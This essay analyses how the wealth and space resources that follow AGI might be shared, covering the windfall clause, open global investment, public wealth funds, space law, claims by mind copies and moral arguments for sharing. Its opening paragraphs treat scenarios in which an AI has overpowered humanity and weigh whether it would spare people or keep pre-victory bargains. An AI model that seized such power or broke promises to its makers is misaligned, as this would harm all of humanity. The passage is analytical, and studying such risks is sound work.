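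But slight concern for humans may not be enough, or may take an unwelcome form. If the AI wanted to dismantle Earth for materials, keeping people alive would require it to give up far more than some sunlight. It might preserve humans as pets, or prefer to simulate them. Yudkowsky notes that all human bodies together could run on 800 gigawatts, about two quadrillionths of the Sun's output, so a small amount of the right kind of concern would be enough at almost any level of wealth.

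An AI might also be unsure that it had really won. It could be inside a test, or a stronger civilisation elsewhere might judge it by how it had treated its makers. If such a power would take everything from an AI that had destroyed humanity, even an AI with linear values should spare Earth's sunlight if it thinks the chance of such punishment is above 4.5 in ten billion. However, a power might instead punish mercy, so the decision depends on the difference between the two probabilities, and nobody knows how to estimate either. Other AIs might not regard destroying humans as treachery if they thought humans too weak to be partners in any bargain.

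An earlier bargain could give the winner a reason to share that abundance does not. While either side could still lose, humans and an AI could each promise the other 1 per cent of the prize. As with a universal floor, a side with logarithmic utility should accept unless it is almost certain to win, while an AI with linear values should accept only if its chance of winning is below one half. The bargain would still depend on the winner keeping its word, which is as much of a problem with an AI as with a government. Paying an AI for work done before anyone has won avoids part of this problem. If the AI has already revealed its goals or helped to make its successors safe, humans keep the benefit even if it would later have broken its promises.

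## Institutions that could guarantee a share

A promise to share is more reliable if an institution holds the money, company shares or legal claims before anyone has won. Proposals range from a contract that an AI company could sign today to a register of who owns which galaxies. Most supporters want such institutions not only as insurance against losing, but also to keep power dispersed, win people's consent to a disruptive change, and leave room for correcting mistakes.

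### Reasons that do not depend on risk aversion

A guaranteed minimum insures the losers, but it cannot prevent domination, because the balance of power depends on how much the winner keeps. Preventing domination takes many independent owners, each with enough to resist. Even a person with linear values, who has no use for insurance, may want this because they do not want to be ruled. To stop any one country from becoming dominant after AGI, Forethought suggests that several countries could develop AGI together, or that democracies other than the United States could take a larger part in making computer chips.

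Sharing can also win consent. Workers can strike, voters can elect opponents of AI, and foreign governments can refuse inspections. Payments for this purpose have to arrive early, whereas insurance pays out only after a loss. They also go to people who can obstruct AI, who may not be those with the most to lose. In the AI Futures Project's recommended scenario, other countries follow rules set by the United States and China in return for data centres, access to AI systems and a share of future wealth. *Introducing Plan A* says this offer is not strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI by itself. The need for consent is therefore a strong reason to share with China, but a weak reason to share with countries that have little influence over AI, such as Bolivia.

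*Liberalism Forever* (2026) defends democracy and markets as institutions for the far future, partly because democracies can correct their errors and accommodate people who disagree about how to live. If a single owner controls everything and is wrong about what makes life good, the mistake may spread to every galaxy. With many owners, some will probably avoid the mistake, and the others can learn from them. But correcting errors requires rules that people can change later, which conflicts with insurance, because an insured person wants their share fixed before anyone knows who has won.

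Wide distribution will also give resources to people with bad ideas. One reader of the AI Futures Project's scenario objected to handing large parts of the universe to religious fundamentalists and other fanatics. Another replied that the obvious alternative was an all-out fight over whose values would prevail, and that agreements to live and let live had worked better than wars of religion. A third worried that believers would tell their AI systems to keep them faithful forever, so their mistakes might never be corrected. Dividing resources among many groups limits how far one group's errors spread, but people trapped in a bad colony would need a right to leave.

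A self-interested person needs an institution that gives them a share even after they have lost, does not rely on the winner's goodwill, and takes so little from the winner that abolishing it is not worth the trouble.

### A contract to give away extreme profits

In *The Windfall Clause* (2020), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that AI companies commit in advance to giving away part of any extremely large profits. They measured profits against the output of the world economy so that the obligation would keep pace with growth. As with income tax bands, each of their illustrative rates applies only to the profit within its band.

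| Annual profit, as a share of world output | Portion given away |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

Suppose world output is $100 trillion and a company makes a profit of $5 trillion. It owes nothing on the first $100 billion, $9 billion on the next $900 billion, and $800 billion on the remaining $4 trillion. The total is $809 billion, or 16 per cent of its profit. Divided among ten billion people, that is only $81 each. If the company's profit were half of world output, it would owe about $21.8 trillion, or $2,200 a person. If the world economy had also grown fiftyfold, each person would get about $109,000 a year.

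A company gives up very little by signing early. If it made $200 billion a year, it would owe $1 billion. If it saw a one-in-a-thousand chance of ever making $5 trillion in a year, its expected payment for that year would be about $0.8 billion. In return, it might gain goodwill from governments, customers and its own staff. The winner's profits trigger the payment, so the contract provides money to people who have lost out.

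Keeping the contract would cost a winner far more than providing a modest floor. A company whose profits were half of world output would have to hand over 44 per cent of them. If the winner had logarithmic utility and the prize were 10³⁰ times the fallback, it would take about a 0.8 per cent risk of failure to deter it from defaulting to keep everything. The equivalent risk for a floor that takes 1 per cent of the prize is 0.015 per cent.

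The company could also avoid paying without openly breaking its word. It could spend its revenue on new factories and so report little profit, or move its best systems to another company that never signed. If it used AI to seize territory or control an army, its gains might not appear in its accounts. A lawsuit would help only if the courts could still force the company to pay.

OpenAI made a related promise in 2019, when it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above the cap to go to the non-profit organisation that controlled the company. In 2025 it restructured and dropped the caps, and the non-profit received about a quarter of the shares instead. Those shares could be worth more than the old promise in many futures, but less in the extreme ones the cap was meant for. OpenAI was still fully subject to the law when it made this change, and the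 officials who oversee charities in California and Delaware did not block it.

### Selling shares to the whole world

A trust that already owns shares does not have to wait for a company to declare a profit. Bostrom's proposal, Open Global Investment, is also based on owning shares in advance. AGI companies would sell shares to people and governments everywhere, including strategic rivals, though each country's holdings might be capped at, say, 20 per cent. Shareholders would gain through dividends and rising share prices, and governments could tax some of their residents' gains to pay for services or grants. Because the leading AI companies already resemble this model, Bostrom thinks its supporters should mainly resist moves away from it, such as nationalisation.

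Bostrom compares open investment with a project owned by the American state. Only 4.2 per cent of the world's people live in the United States. Even if all of them had equal stakes in the project, the global distribution would have a Gini coefficient of about 0.96, on a scale where 0 means everyone has the same and 1 means one person has everything. He estimates the coefficient for current stock ownership at 0.90 to 0.92. By this measure, open investment is less unequal, and taxes on the profits would widen its advantage. But both figures are much closer to 1 than to 0, and the poorest half of humanity would own next to nothing under either arrangement.

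A tiny shareholding might be enough for a selfish person. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion later acquires half of the reachable universe. Someone who had bought $200 of its shares, and whose stake had not been diluted by new ones, would own a ten-billionth of the universe, which is an equal share among ten billion people. Not everybody could do this, since ten billion people spending $200 each would need twice as many shares as exist. The investment would also be worthless if another contender acquired the resources instead. A careful buyer would therefore need shares in every contender, but secret and government projects don't sell any.

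People without savings would get nothing directly. Bostrom suggests that governments, charities, religious organisations and national investment funds could buy shares on their behalf. He accepts that a project run by the United Nations would include more people, but doubts that those who now have power and money would agree to it, or that it could move fast enough.

A company can be widely owned but controlled by a few people. In one of Bostrom's illustrations, the shares that anyone in the world can buy carry one vote each, a second class carries ten, and a third, which could go to founders and other key parties, carries 1,000. If those classes made up 89, 10 and 1 per cent of the shares, the third class would have 84 per cent of the votes. Its holders would run the company, though investors would still be insured.

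Open investment depends less on the company's goodwill than on that of its host government, which could seize the whole business. If foreigners owned half, seizing their shares would double what the host country held, so it would be as tempting as breaking an even split with a rival. Bostrom would make seizure harder by spreading data centres across several countries and writing protections into treaties. He also mentions hardware that a group of parties could jointly disable. His main hope is that powerful people in the host country would own shares too, and would not want to weaken the property laws that protect their holdings.

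That hope may not extend to the ownership of galaxies. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger thezvi asks why anyone should expect property rights to be respected without limit when their long-term survival is uncertain even on Earth. He adds that if AI systems can own capital, they will end up with all of it, because they will invest it best. In that case, the share register would survive, but humans would own a shrinking part of the assets it recorded.

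### Public wealth funds

A public wealth fund invests on behalf of a whole population, so people receive money from it without having to buy anything. Alaska's began in 1976, when voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of the state's royalties from oil and other minerals into a permanent fund. Since 1982 the fund has paid nearly every resident an equal yearly dividend, regardless of income or employment. It is now worth more than $80 billion, or over $100,000 per resident.

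Alaska's constitution protects the principal of the state's Permanent Fund, but not the dividend paid to residents. When oil revenue collapsed in 2016, the governor vetoed about half the money for dividends, so each resident got $1,022 instead of roughly $2,050. The next year, the state's supreme court ruled that the dividend depends on the legislature's annual budget like any other spending. In 2025 residents received $1,000, the same amount as in 1982, when a dollar bought more than three times as much. Although politicians needed residents' votes, they still found the dividend easier to cut than other spending.

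An AI fund could follow the same model, with shares in AI companies in place of oil royalties. If a fund for ten billion people held 1 per cent of a prize of 10³⁰, it could provide the floor described earlier, which nearly every contender with logarithmic utility should accept. If the government buys the shares or accepts them as tax before any company has won, the fund already owns them, and a winner that doesn't want to share has to take them away. If the government instead promises to tax the winner afterwards, the public holds nothing until the tax is collected.

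The dividend in the *Introducing Plan A* summary is closer to such a tax. It rises with the production of computing power, from $25,000 per person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, both adjusted for sharply falling prices. Pegging the payment to computing power would protect people from a mistaken forecast of economic growth, but they would still depend on the government to keep control of the machines and continue paying.

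Under a 2025 law, the United States government also puts $1,000 into an account for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, to be invested in a broad range of American shares. These children, who will become adults in the 2040s, may therefore own a little of whichever listed company does best, but nothing of a company that stays private.

National funds do not cover foreigners. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI* considers what would happen if the American government shared nothing with other countries and American billionaires gave foreigners 1 per cent of their wealth. The billionaires' wealth would have to double 16 times, growing about 70,000-fold, before the gift came to $500,000 for every person on Earth. That would take eight years if it doubled every six months. The billionaires could easily afford the gift, but it would be voluntary. A fund that already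 included foreigners would at least give them a claim that someone would have to repudiate.

### Dividing space in *AI 2040*

The epilogue to *AI 2040* and its space-governance supplement describe a scheme that goes much further than a share of company profits. It would distribute claims on space widely, let people trade them for property on Earth, and forbid some uses of them, such as slavery and torture. Each person's claim would be worth, on average, about a ten-billionth of the reachable universe. Replying to readers' comments, one of the scenario's authors said that sufficiently wise AI systems should settle most of these questions, and that the scheme was included to show what a solution might look like.

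The supplement considers releasing resources in stages, with 10 per cent now, another 10 per cent in a century, another in a millennium, and so on. An insured person would lose little from this. With logarithmic utility and a prize 10²⁰ times the fallback, an equal share of the first tenth provides 45 per cent of the possible gain, compared with 50 per cent for an equal share of everything. The other nine-tenths of the universe would remain available for people who knew more. But a winner who seized power in the meantime might cancel the later stages, so a self-interested person should count only on the first.

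Opinions differ on whether to keep so much in reserve. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that if groups rush to settle space with few rules, humanity may find it much harder to agree later to ban a dangerous weapon or to reflect before taking irreversible steps. *Liberalism Forever* criticises proposals for a "long reflection" because they sound liberal in the abstract but could require illiberal measures in practice, since somebody would have to stop people from leaving the solar system until the reflection was over. Staged release is a compromise, but it still needs an authority strong enough to guard the unreleased nine-tenths.

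The epilogue also describes a plan that reserves 10 per cent of resources for people who have behaved altruistically. Each recipient would get a thousand times an equal share if a million people qualified, or ten times an equal share if 100 million did. The extra would be worth little to someone with satiable wants, but someone with linear values would do almost anything to qualify. The scenario's critic expects people to aim at whatever the judges measure instead of at doing good. The judges would also have enormous power, since each decision about a person's character could be worth many galaxies.

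The plan leads to unequal holdings because people can sell their tickets. Another reader doubted that many would, or that buyers could afford them. All the world's assets are worth about $500 trillion, so if their owners spent everything on the ten billion tickets, they could pay at most $50,000 per ticket. But buyers would not need to pay that much. The richest 1 per cent own almost half of the world's wealth. With a tenth of that share, they could offer $5,000 per ticket for half of all the tickets, and $5,000 is more than many people earn in a year. The outcome would depend on how badly ticket owners needed cash and how well they understood what they were selling.

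### Russia's vouchers

In 1992, the Russian government began giving citizens vouchers with a face value of 10,000 roubles, which they were free to sell at once, exchange for shares in state companies or put into an investment fund. About 144 million people collected one. Prices rose roughly 26-fold that year, wiping out many families' savings, and few people could judge what a factory was worth. Vouchers usually sold for about $5 to $20. The economists Maxim Boycko, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, who had worked on the programme, calculated that at these prices all of Russian industry was worth less than $12 billion, about as much as one large American food company.

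The scenario's critic uses Russia as a warning about tradable claims, but the sale of vouchers was only one cause of what followed. Recipients sold perhaps a third of the vouchers for cash. They put many of the others into investment funds, many of which collapsed, or into the companies where they worked. Managers often came to control the workers' shares in those companies. Some of the most valuable property never went into the voucher auctions. In 1995 the government pledged its remaining stakes in several oil and metal companies to banks in return for loans, in auctions that the bankers often ran. A bank controlled by Mikhail Khodorkovsky acquired 78 per cent of the oil company Yukos for about $309 million. Less than two years later, Yukos had a market value of around $9 billion.

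The economists Sergei Guriev and Andrei Rachinsky found that by 2003, 22 private owners or groups of partners controlled about two-fifths of the sales of the large Russian industrial firms they studied. A ban on selling vouchers would have slowed this concentration but would not have stopped managers or banks from gaining control of firms. If a government distributes claims to galaxies while insiders control the auctions and the courts, a ban on selling the claims would protect holders only from their own mistakes.

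Russia's experience suggests paying people a reliable income before letting them trade. Someone who receives a dividend of $25,000 a year does not need to sell a galaxy for food, and can wait until they understand its value. A waiting period would serve the same purpose, and the supplement suggests one, though it describes the idea as somewhat paternalistic. Very low prices are also a risk for buyers. If a few people had bought most of the universe for less than 1 per cent of the world's wealth, a later government could easily declare the sales unfair and reverse them.

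### Shares that nobody can sell

The critic would ban all sales of a share, along with loans and long leases that amount to a sale. People already accept that they cannot sell themselves into slavery or, in most countries, sell their organs, and Americans accept that they cannot sign away their future Social Security payments. Owners could still use their share or have machines mine it and send the output home. The critic's main reason for the ban is that resources might determine how long people live.

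The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act of 1971 shows how a rule against selling can work for decades. To settle land claims, Congress gave about 80,000 Alaska Natives shares in new regional and village companies, which received 44 million acres and nearly $1 billion. Nobody could sell the shares for 20 years. Before that period ended, many shareholders feared that outsiders would buy the companies and their land, so Congress extended the ban until each company's shareholders vote to lift it. The regional companies have kept it. Because the owners decide as a group, a person in urgent need of cash cannot weaken everyone else's position by selling.

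The ban rules out the trades in risk described earlier, between people with linear values and cautious people, and it stops anyone from exchanging a distant galaxy they will never visit for something they want now. A narrower rule could keep most of the ban's benefit by letting people sell nine-tenths of their share but never the last tenth. With logarithmic utility and a prize of 10²⁰, a person who sold the nine-tenths and wasted the proceeds would still have 45 per cent of the possible gain.

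Making shares inalienable does not deter anyone from seizing them. *on owning galaxies* argues that today's claims will not survive superintelligence, and this applies just as much to claims that nobody may sell. If the shares add up to the whole universe, a winner has as much to gain by seizing them as by breaking any other promise of equal division. The shares would be much easier to keep if they covered only a small part of space and the winner could have the rest.

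The critic's other idea is to divide only the resources within 1,000 light years now and let a future competition or civic process assign each later shell, also 1,000 light years thick. The first region contains roughly ten million stars, or one for every thousand people. Even a thousandth of the Sun's output is about twenty billion times humanity's current energy use. Reaching the 13.3 billion light years that the fastest probes could travel would take some 13 million rounds, so an error in one round would affect only a small part of the whole. But each round would give rivals another reason to compete for position before it began.

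Someone also has to govern the later rounds. If shares go to states instead of individuals, an oppressive government could receive a region of space to rule forever. If a future majority decides, the minority depends on its goodwill. Later rounds are therefore better for correcting mistakes than for insurance, which would have to come entirely from the nearest thousand light years.

### Who counts as a person

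Dividing anything per head becomes difficult when people can copy themselves. If digital minds are possible and every copy counts, a person who made ten billion copies of themselves would own half of a universe previously divided among ten billion people.

Others would do the same. Suppose that *m* claimants share a prize of *W*, and that making another copy costs *c*. While *m* is large, each copy brings its maker an additional *W/m*, so copying is worthwhile until

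*W/m = c*.

If *W* is 10²⁰ times the fallback and a copy costs as much as the fallback, people will keep making copies until there are 10²⁰ claimants, each with a share worth no more than the fallback. The guarantee would then be worthless, even if nobody had broken the rules.

One remedy is to treat a person and all their copies as a single claimant, which the critic suggests for clones. This works well while the copies are identical. After a century apart, however, they may be as different as siblings and want different things, yet each would still get only a fraction of an ordinary person's share. The rule would also not stop someone from raising many children, or from designing new minds that reliably supported their maker without being copies.

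Another remedy is to close the register on a past date and let later people inherit. If each of ten billion people starts with ten billion stars and the population grows by 1 per cent a year, then after a thousand years each original owner has about 21,000 descendants, with fewer than half a million stars each. After two thousand years, the descendants have about 23 stars each, and after three thousand, about a thousand people share each star. The Alaska Native companies ran into a small version of this problem within a generation, because the law gave no shares to anyone born after it passed. Some companies later voted to issue shares to younger members, which diluted everyone else's.

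A fixed register of owners protects the people who are deciding now, but their descendants would get only what their parents chose to give them. That is enough for a purely self-interested argument, but it is a poor way to disperse power, because most people would eventually own almost nothing while a few long-lived owners without children kept their original billions of stars.

Copying minds would distort votes as well as shares. Forethought suggests that enforcers aboard space probes could accept new prohibitions if everyone voted for them. If a simple majority could change the rules, a person with enough copies could rewrite them and legally take other people's property. Any institution that allocates votes or shares per person will need a rule about which minds qualify before minds become cheap to make.

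### What space law allows

No government can currently lawfully grant ownership of stars. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to appropriate space or celestial bodies by claiming sovereignty, by occupying them or by any other means. It describes the exploration and use of space as the province of all humankind and leaves every country free to take part. Each country must authorise and supervise what its companies do in space, so private companies are not exempt. A state that gave citizens ownership of an asteroid would arguably be appropriating it through them.

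The treaty is less clear about resources that have already been extracted. The United States has recognised its citizens' ownership of resources they extract from space since 2015, and other countries have passed similar laws. According to The Blaze's *Trump’s space order shows why the Outer Space Treaty must go*, the US Department of Energy has agreed to buy helium-3 from the Moon, for delivery by 2029. By some estimates the gas is worth $20 million a kilogram. If it is legal to extract resources without owning the territory, a country with the best machines could take a great deal without making the territorial claims the treaty forbids, and the treaty would not require it to pay anybody else.

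On 3 November 2026, President Trump signed an "American Declaration of Freedom in Space", which describes a future of Americans settling the solar system under American law. Fakti.bg's *Trump Announces Who Owns the Solar System* (2026) notes that the declaration refers to the country's international obligations and does not change them. *Trump declares 'American space superiority for all eternity' in election night proclamation* (2026) reports that it also creates no programmes and provides no money. An opinion column in The Blaze goes further than the declaration and calls for the United States to leave the Outer Space Treaty. Any member may withdraw with a year's notice, so the treaty restrains a leading power only while that power chooses to remain a member.

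In *Why current space race could turn fatal*, the space lawyer Steer compares the Outer Space Treaty to a national constitution because it sets out lasting principles and needs to be supplemented by more detailed rules that countries can change more easily. The allocation in *AI 2040* would require such rules, and probably a new treaty, since private titles to galaxies are hard to reconcile with the current treaty's ban on appropriation.

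Deep-seabed mining provides one model. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a company from a rich country that applies to explore the international seabed must generally offer two areas of equal estimated value. An international authority keeps one for itself or for developing countries, and the company gets the other. Since the company does not know which it will get, it has reason to make them equal. In *Governing the Commons Beyond Earth*, Ternier leans towards similar rules for resources near Earth, and contrasts them with James Schwartz's proposal to give states mining rights, much as the International Telecommunication Union coordinates radio frequencies and satellite orbits.

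Under the seabed rules, people with no hope of mining anything would receive money before a winner had extracted the resources. But by 2025 the authority had not licensed any commercial mining. The United States never joined the convention, and in April 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed up American licences for mining in international waters.

Countries can agree much faster if they leave most of the world out. *Carving up the future* recounts how Spain and Portugal signed a treaty dividing the non-Christian world between them within 15 months of Columbus's return from the Americas in March 1493. They had no maps of the land and did not know that it was a new continent. The people who lived there had no say. France and England also got nothing, and they ignored the line as soon as they had the ships to do so. Two AI powers could agree just as quickly to divide the stars, but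 if one of them had a decisive strategic advantage, the excluded countries would never gain the power to ignore the agreement.

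## Moral reasons for sharing and where they part from self-interest

If two powers divide the stars between them and keep to the agreement, neither has a self-interested complaint, but the people they left out have a moral one. How much those people should get depends on why leaving them out is wrong. Some moral arguments support a modest payment, others support an equal share, and one could justify giving nearly everything to whoever would use it best.

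### Compensation for an imposed risk

Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of artificial intelligence. If a company on another continent builds a superintelligence that kills everyone, she dies too, so fairness requires that she receive some of the benefit if things go well. They generalise this into a Risk Compensation Principle, under which policymakers should consider compensating people for the risks that others impose on them, even if the harm never happens. The principle matters most when nobody could compensate the victims afterwards, because they would be dead or whoever harmed them could not afford to pay.

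Suppose the project has a probability *r* of killing the girl. To leave her no worse off on average, success has to make her life 1/(1 − *r*) times as good. That means about 11 per cent better if the risk is 10 per cent, a third better if it is 25 per cent, and four times as good if it is 75 per cent. A tiny fraction of the reachable universe could probably achieve this, but more comfort alone might not. In Jones's example with a gamma of 2, no amount of consumption makes up for more than a one-in-seven risk of death, so above that risk she would also need extra years of life.

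Bostrom and his co-authors say that each person's share of the benefits should be "commensurate" with their share of the risk. Since everyone on Earth faces much the same danger, this could mean equal shares. But the developers could reply that they should get more because they also contributed work and money. The principle therefore supports a minimum share for everyone more clearly than an equal division.

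Paying the girl also does not settle whether anyone may risk her life. Her parents might refuse the risk at any price. Bostrom and his co-authors raise a different problem. Innovators often create benefits that nobody pays them for, so charging them for every risk without rewarding them for those benefits could discourage useful work more than doing neither.

### Welfare, priority and having enough

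Utilitarians judge an outcome by the total well-being in it. Like Harsanyi's impartial observer, they favour dividing a fixed total equally when everyone benefits from resources in the same way and each addition to a person's share helps less than the last. The usual objection, that redistribution discourages work and so shrinks the total, is much weaker when machines do the work. A reader of *contra the ai 2040 epilogue on permanent inequality* argues that people now defend inequality as a reward for talent and effort, or as something markets need, and that neither defence would hold after superintelligence.

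Some philosophers think that a benefit of a given size matters more if it goes to someone worse off. Derek Parfit called this the priority view. Suppose a government can add either 10 units of well-being to a person who has 100 or 9 units to a person who has 10. A utilitarian would choose the 10 units. Someone who measures moral value by the square root of each person's well-being would choose the 9, because they add about 1.2 to the total, while the 10 units add about 0.5.

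Giving priority to the worse off does not necessarily strengthen the case for equal shares over a floor. With logarithmic utility, a floor that takes 1 per cent of a prize of 10³⁰ provides 90 per cent of the benefit of equal shares. The square-root weighting raises this to 95 per cent, because the floor provides the gains that matter most. The priority view also gives no reason to destroy a winner's surplus galaxies to make people more equal. Once every human has a generous floor, the worst-off beings may well be animals or digital minds, in which case the next resources should go to them.

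Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that equality has no moral importance in itself and that what matters is whether everyone has enough. On this view, known as sufficiency, people are entitled to a minimum and have no complaint about who owns the rest. It is hard to decide how much is enough. The essay against the *AI 2040* epilogue points out that people in rich countries rarely die of famine or plague, which has exposed other causes of death, such as lacking a home, being unable to get a medicine or leaving an illness untreated. If resources can buy thousands of years of life, a minimum that seems lavish today may still leave its recipients to die of things that richer people can prevent.

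The essay also warns that a qualified claim may lose its qualification as it spreads. "A permanent underclass is acceptable if everyone is rich" could turn into "a permanent underclass is acceptable". This is a reason to state the sufficiency view carefully, but it does not show that the view is false.

### Who owns what nobody made

Nobody made the galaxies, so nobody can claim them by having produced them. John Locke argued in 1689 that people originally held the Earth in common and could come to own parts of it by working on them, as long as they left "enough, and as good" for others. A man who drinks from a river harms nobody, because a whole river remains. The reachable universe is vast but finite. If ten billion people have equal claims to it, anyone who takes more than a ten-billionth leaves too little for the others to take as much.

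Robert Nozick, in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), doubted that work could establish such large claims. He asked whether an astronaut who clears a patch of ground on Mars comes to own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. A winner whose probe lands on one asteroid faces the same question about the rest of the galaxy.

Nozick also read Locke's condition, known as the proviso, much more permissively. On his reading, a person may take an unowned thing as long as others are left no worse off than if they could still use it freely. Someone who took the only waterhole in a desert could not charge whatever he liked for the water. But a researcher who invents a drug from common materials may refuse to sell it, because other people are no worse off than if he had never invented it.

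A winner could argue that superintelligence is like the drug. Without it, nobody could reach another galaxy, so taking a billion of them deprives nobody of anything. If that is right, the winner owes almost nothing for distant galaxies, although blocking the Sun's light would still violate the proviso. The argument is much weaker if others would soon have built the same technology. A rival five years behind would lose galaxies it could otherwise have reached after a journey of billions of years. G. A. Cohen criticised Nozick for comparing private ownership only with a world where things stay unowned, ignoring what others might have done with them or agreed to share.

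Thomas Paine proposed a way to let people own land while honouring everyone's original claim to it. In *Agrarian Justice* (1797), he argued that landowners owed the rest of society a rent. A tax on inheritances would fund payments to everyone of £15 at the age of 21 and £10 a year from the age of 50. He described the money as a right, not charity. Applied to space, his scheme would let a few companies develop the galaxies but require them to pay everyone else for the loss of a common inheritance.

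Equal shares become much smaller if future people also have a claim. An equal share for each of ten billion people could support 10²⁵ human lives, but each share would support only one life if everyone the resources could ever support had an equal claim.

### When use matters more than ownership

A total utilitarian counts the well-being of everyone who ever lives, including people who will exist only if someone creates them. For someone with these linear values, enriching existing people soon becomes a small part of the good that resources can do. A floor that took 1 per cent of the cosmic endowment would benefit ten billion people with resources that could support 10³³ lives. A total utilitarian might instead give each of those people enough for a million ordinary lives, which would take one part in 10¹⁹ of the total, and devote the rest to new people.

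On this view, how owners use their resources matters most. A single owner of the universe who spent a tenth of it on good lives would do ten times as much good as ten billion equal owners who each spent a hundredth of their share that way. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) considers the possibility that the best use of resources produces more than a thousand times as much value as nearly all other likely uses. If so, the value of the future would depend almost entirely on the fraction of resources that went to people who chose the best use, and raising that fraction from 5 to 6 per cent would make the future about a fifth better.

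Forethought is agnostic about whether the best uses of resources are much better than others. In one survey it cites, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. That suggests a few experiences may be far better than most. But the perceived strength of light and sound typically rises only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and pleasure may behave similarly.

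Even very rich owners may not do good. If personal wants are soon met while the value of moral spending keeps growing in proportion to the amount spent, someone who cares only slightly about morality should spend almost all of a vast fortune on it. Forethought replies that selfish wants, such as long life and high rank, may also absorb any amount of wealth. People who do act on their moral beliefs may be mistaken, and might, for example, use their galaxies to build temples to a god who does not exist.

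A total utilitarian has no general reason to prefer wide ownership, and one who is competing for resources might even think it right to win and keep everything. But several contenders could each believe this about themselves, and most of them would have to be wrong. Wide ownership protects against that error, and it may also change what self-interested owners choose to do.

### A million galaxy owners

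Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) describes a society of a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each owner can use their galaxy to run simulations of themselves or to create "consensium", Forethought's name for something that everyone values, such as civilisations of flourishing people. Each owner values a galaxy of their own simulations a thousand times as much as a galaxy of consensium, and does not value other people's simulations at all.

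Suppose a million owners each have one galaxy, and each values a galaxy of their own simulations at 1 and a galaxy of consensium at 0.001. If they act alone, they all choose simulations and each gets 1. If they all agree to create consensium instead, each gets a million times 0.001, or 1,000. The agreement is worthwhile once more than 1,000 owners join. A single person with the same preferences who owned all million galaxies would create only simulations.

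Economists call something a public good if people benefit from it whether or not they contributed to it. Consensium is a moral public good, because people want it to exist for moral reasons and not for their own use. As with other public goods, people are tempted to let others contribute. An owner who breaks the agreement while everyone else keeps it gets 1 from their own galaxy and 999.999 from the others, a total of 1,000.999. Every owner gains 0.999 by breaking the agreement, but if they all break it, each gets 1 instead of 1,000.

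In another of Forethought's examples, ten billion people have $100 trillion between them. Each also wants ordinary goods, such as food and shelter, whose value falls quickly. A person's utility is

*√x + 0.025y + (5 × 10⁻¹²)g*,

where *x* is their spending on ordinary goods, *y* is their spending on their own simulations, and *g* is everyone's combined spending on consensium.

| Who controls the money | Ordinary goods | Own simulations | Consensium |
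|---|---|---|---|
| One person | $400 | almost $100 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting alone | $4 trillion | $96 trillion | $0 |
| Ten billion people acting together | $1 trillion | $0 | $99 trillion |

A dollar spent on simulations adds 0.025 to the owner's utility. When people act together, each dollar a person gives up brings ten billion dollars of consensium, which adds 0.05 to that person's utility. This raises each person's utility from 260 to 505, but someone who didn't contribute while everyone else did would have about 755. The agreement also needs more than five billion people, because with fewer, each person would gain more by spending the dollar on simulations.

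Dividing resources without a way to cooperate can be worse than leaving them with one person. Suppose people get diminishing returns from spending on themselves and on the shared good, with utility √*x* + 0.1√*g*, where *x* now means everything they spend on themselves. Forethought's equations imply that a dictator would spend about 1 per cent of all resources on the shared good. A million equal owners acting alone would spend about a millionth of 1 per cent in total, because each is much poorer than the dictator and still has pressing uses for their own money. If they acted together, they would spend 99.99 per cent.

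A contract that takes effect only when enough people sign can fail to solve the problem, because a person gains by signing only if their signature makes the difference. Forethought imagines 1,000 people who value spending on consensium 1 per cent as much as spending on themselves. Each would pay $1 if at least 900 signed, and success would give each signer a benefit worth $9. In equilibrium, each signs with a probability of about 89.5 per cent, and the contract succeeds about a third of the time. With 100 million people who value consensium 0.001 per cent as much as their own spending, success would give each signer a benefit worth $900 for $1, but the contract would almost never succeed. Forethought puts the chance at 0.001 per cent, though its own equation gives about 0.1 per cent.

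Requiring everyone to sign would remove the temptation, but one mistaken or stubborn person could then block the agreement. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about consensium, so that they would not be asked to pay. Forethought therefore favours wide ownership under a government that can tax people for goods they have voted for. The drawback is that a tax also takes money from people who do not want what the majority chose.

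People may also cooperate on the wrong things. If a nationalist values a benefit to the nation 100 times as much as consensium, cooperating with a billion compatriots is worth ten times as much to them as cooperating with ten billion people worldwide. Large groups could agree to punish wrongdoers excessively or to leave galaxies empty. And if people spend fixed fractions of their wealth on themselves and on moral causes, as many seem to do today, neither cooperation nor wide ownership changes the total spent on moral causes.

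Forethought discusses a theory under which even a dictator would fund consensium. If the universe contains enormous numbers of agents who reason alike, one agent's generosity is evidence that the others are generous too, though it cannot influence them. Some decision theorists think an agent should act on such evidence. The idea is controversial, but if it is right, there is much less need for wide ownership.

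This argument does not require everyone to own resources. If people value their own simulations a thousand times as much as consensium, a million owners are enough to make cooperation very attractive, even if the rest of humanity owns nothing. Forethought thinks ratios of a few thousand or a few million are quite plausible and a few billion somewhat plausible, but only the highest ratios would require billions of owners.

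### When a share goes to a tyrant

Wide ownership would also give resources to people who would use them cruelly. Under the American-Chinese deal described in *Introducing Plan A*, each country would probably give its AI systems its own values or leave that choice to companies and individuals. One critic of the plan objects that an enforceable deal could give a dictator lasting power over as many as 10⁵² future people. Even if their lives were worth living, they would have no way to remove him.

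Refusing to share does not necessarily reduce this danger. Suppose that a decent government would produce 100 units of value if it controlled the whole universe, and a cruel one would produce −100. If value is proportional to the share of the universe controlled, an equal division and a contest with even odds both have an expected value of 0. If the decent side had an 80 per cent chance of winning, the contest would be worth 60, which is better than an equal division. But if the contest also carried a 25 per cent risk of extinction, which counts as 0, its value would fall to 45, about the same as a safe deal that gave the decent side 73 per cent of the universe.

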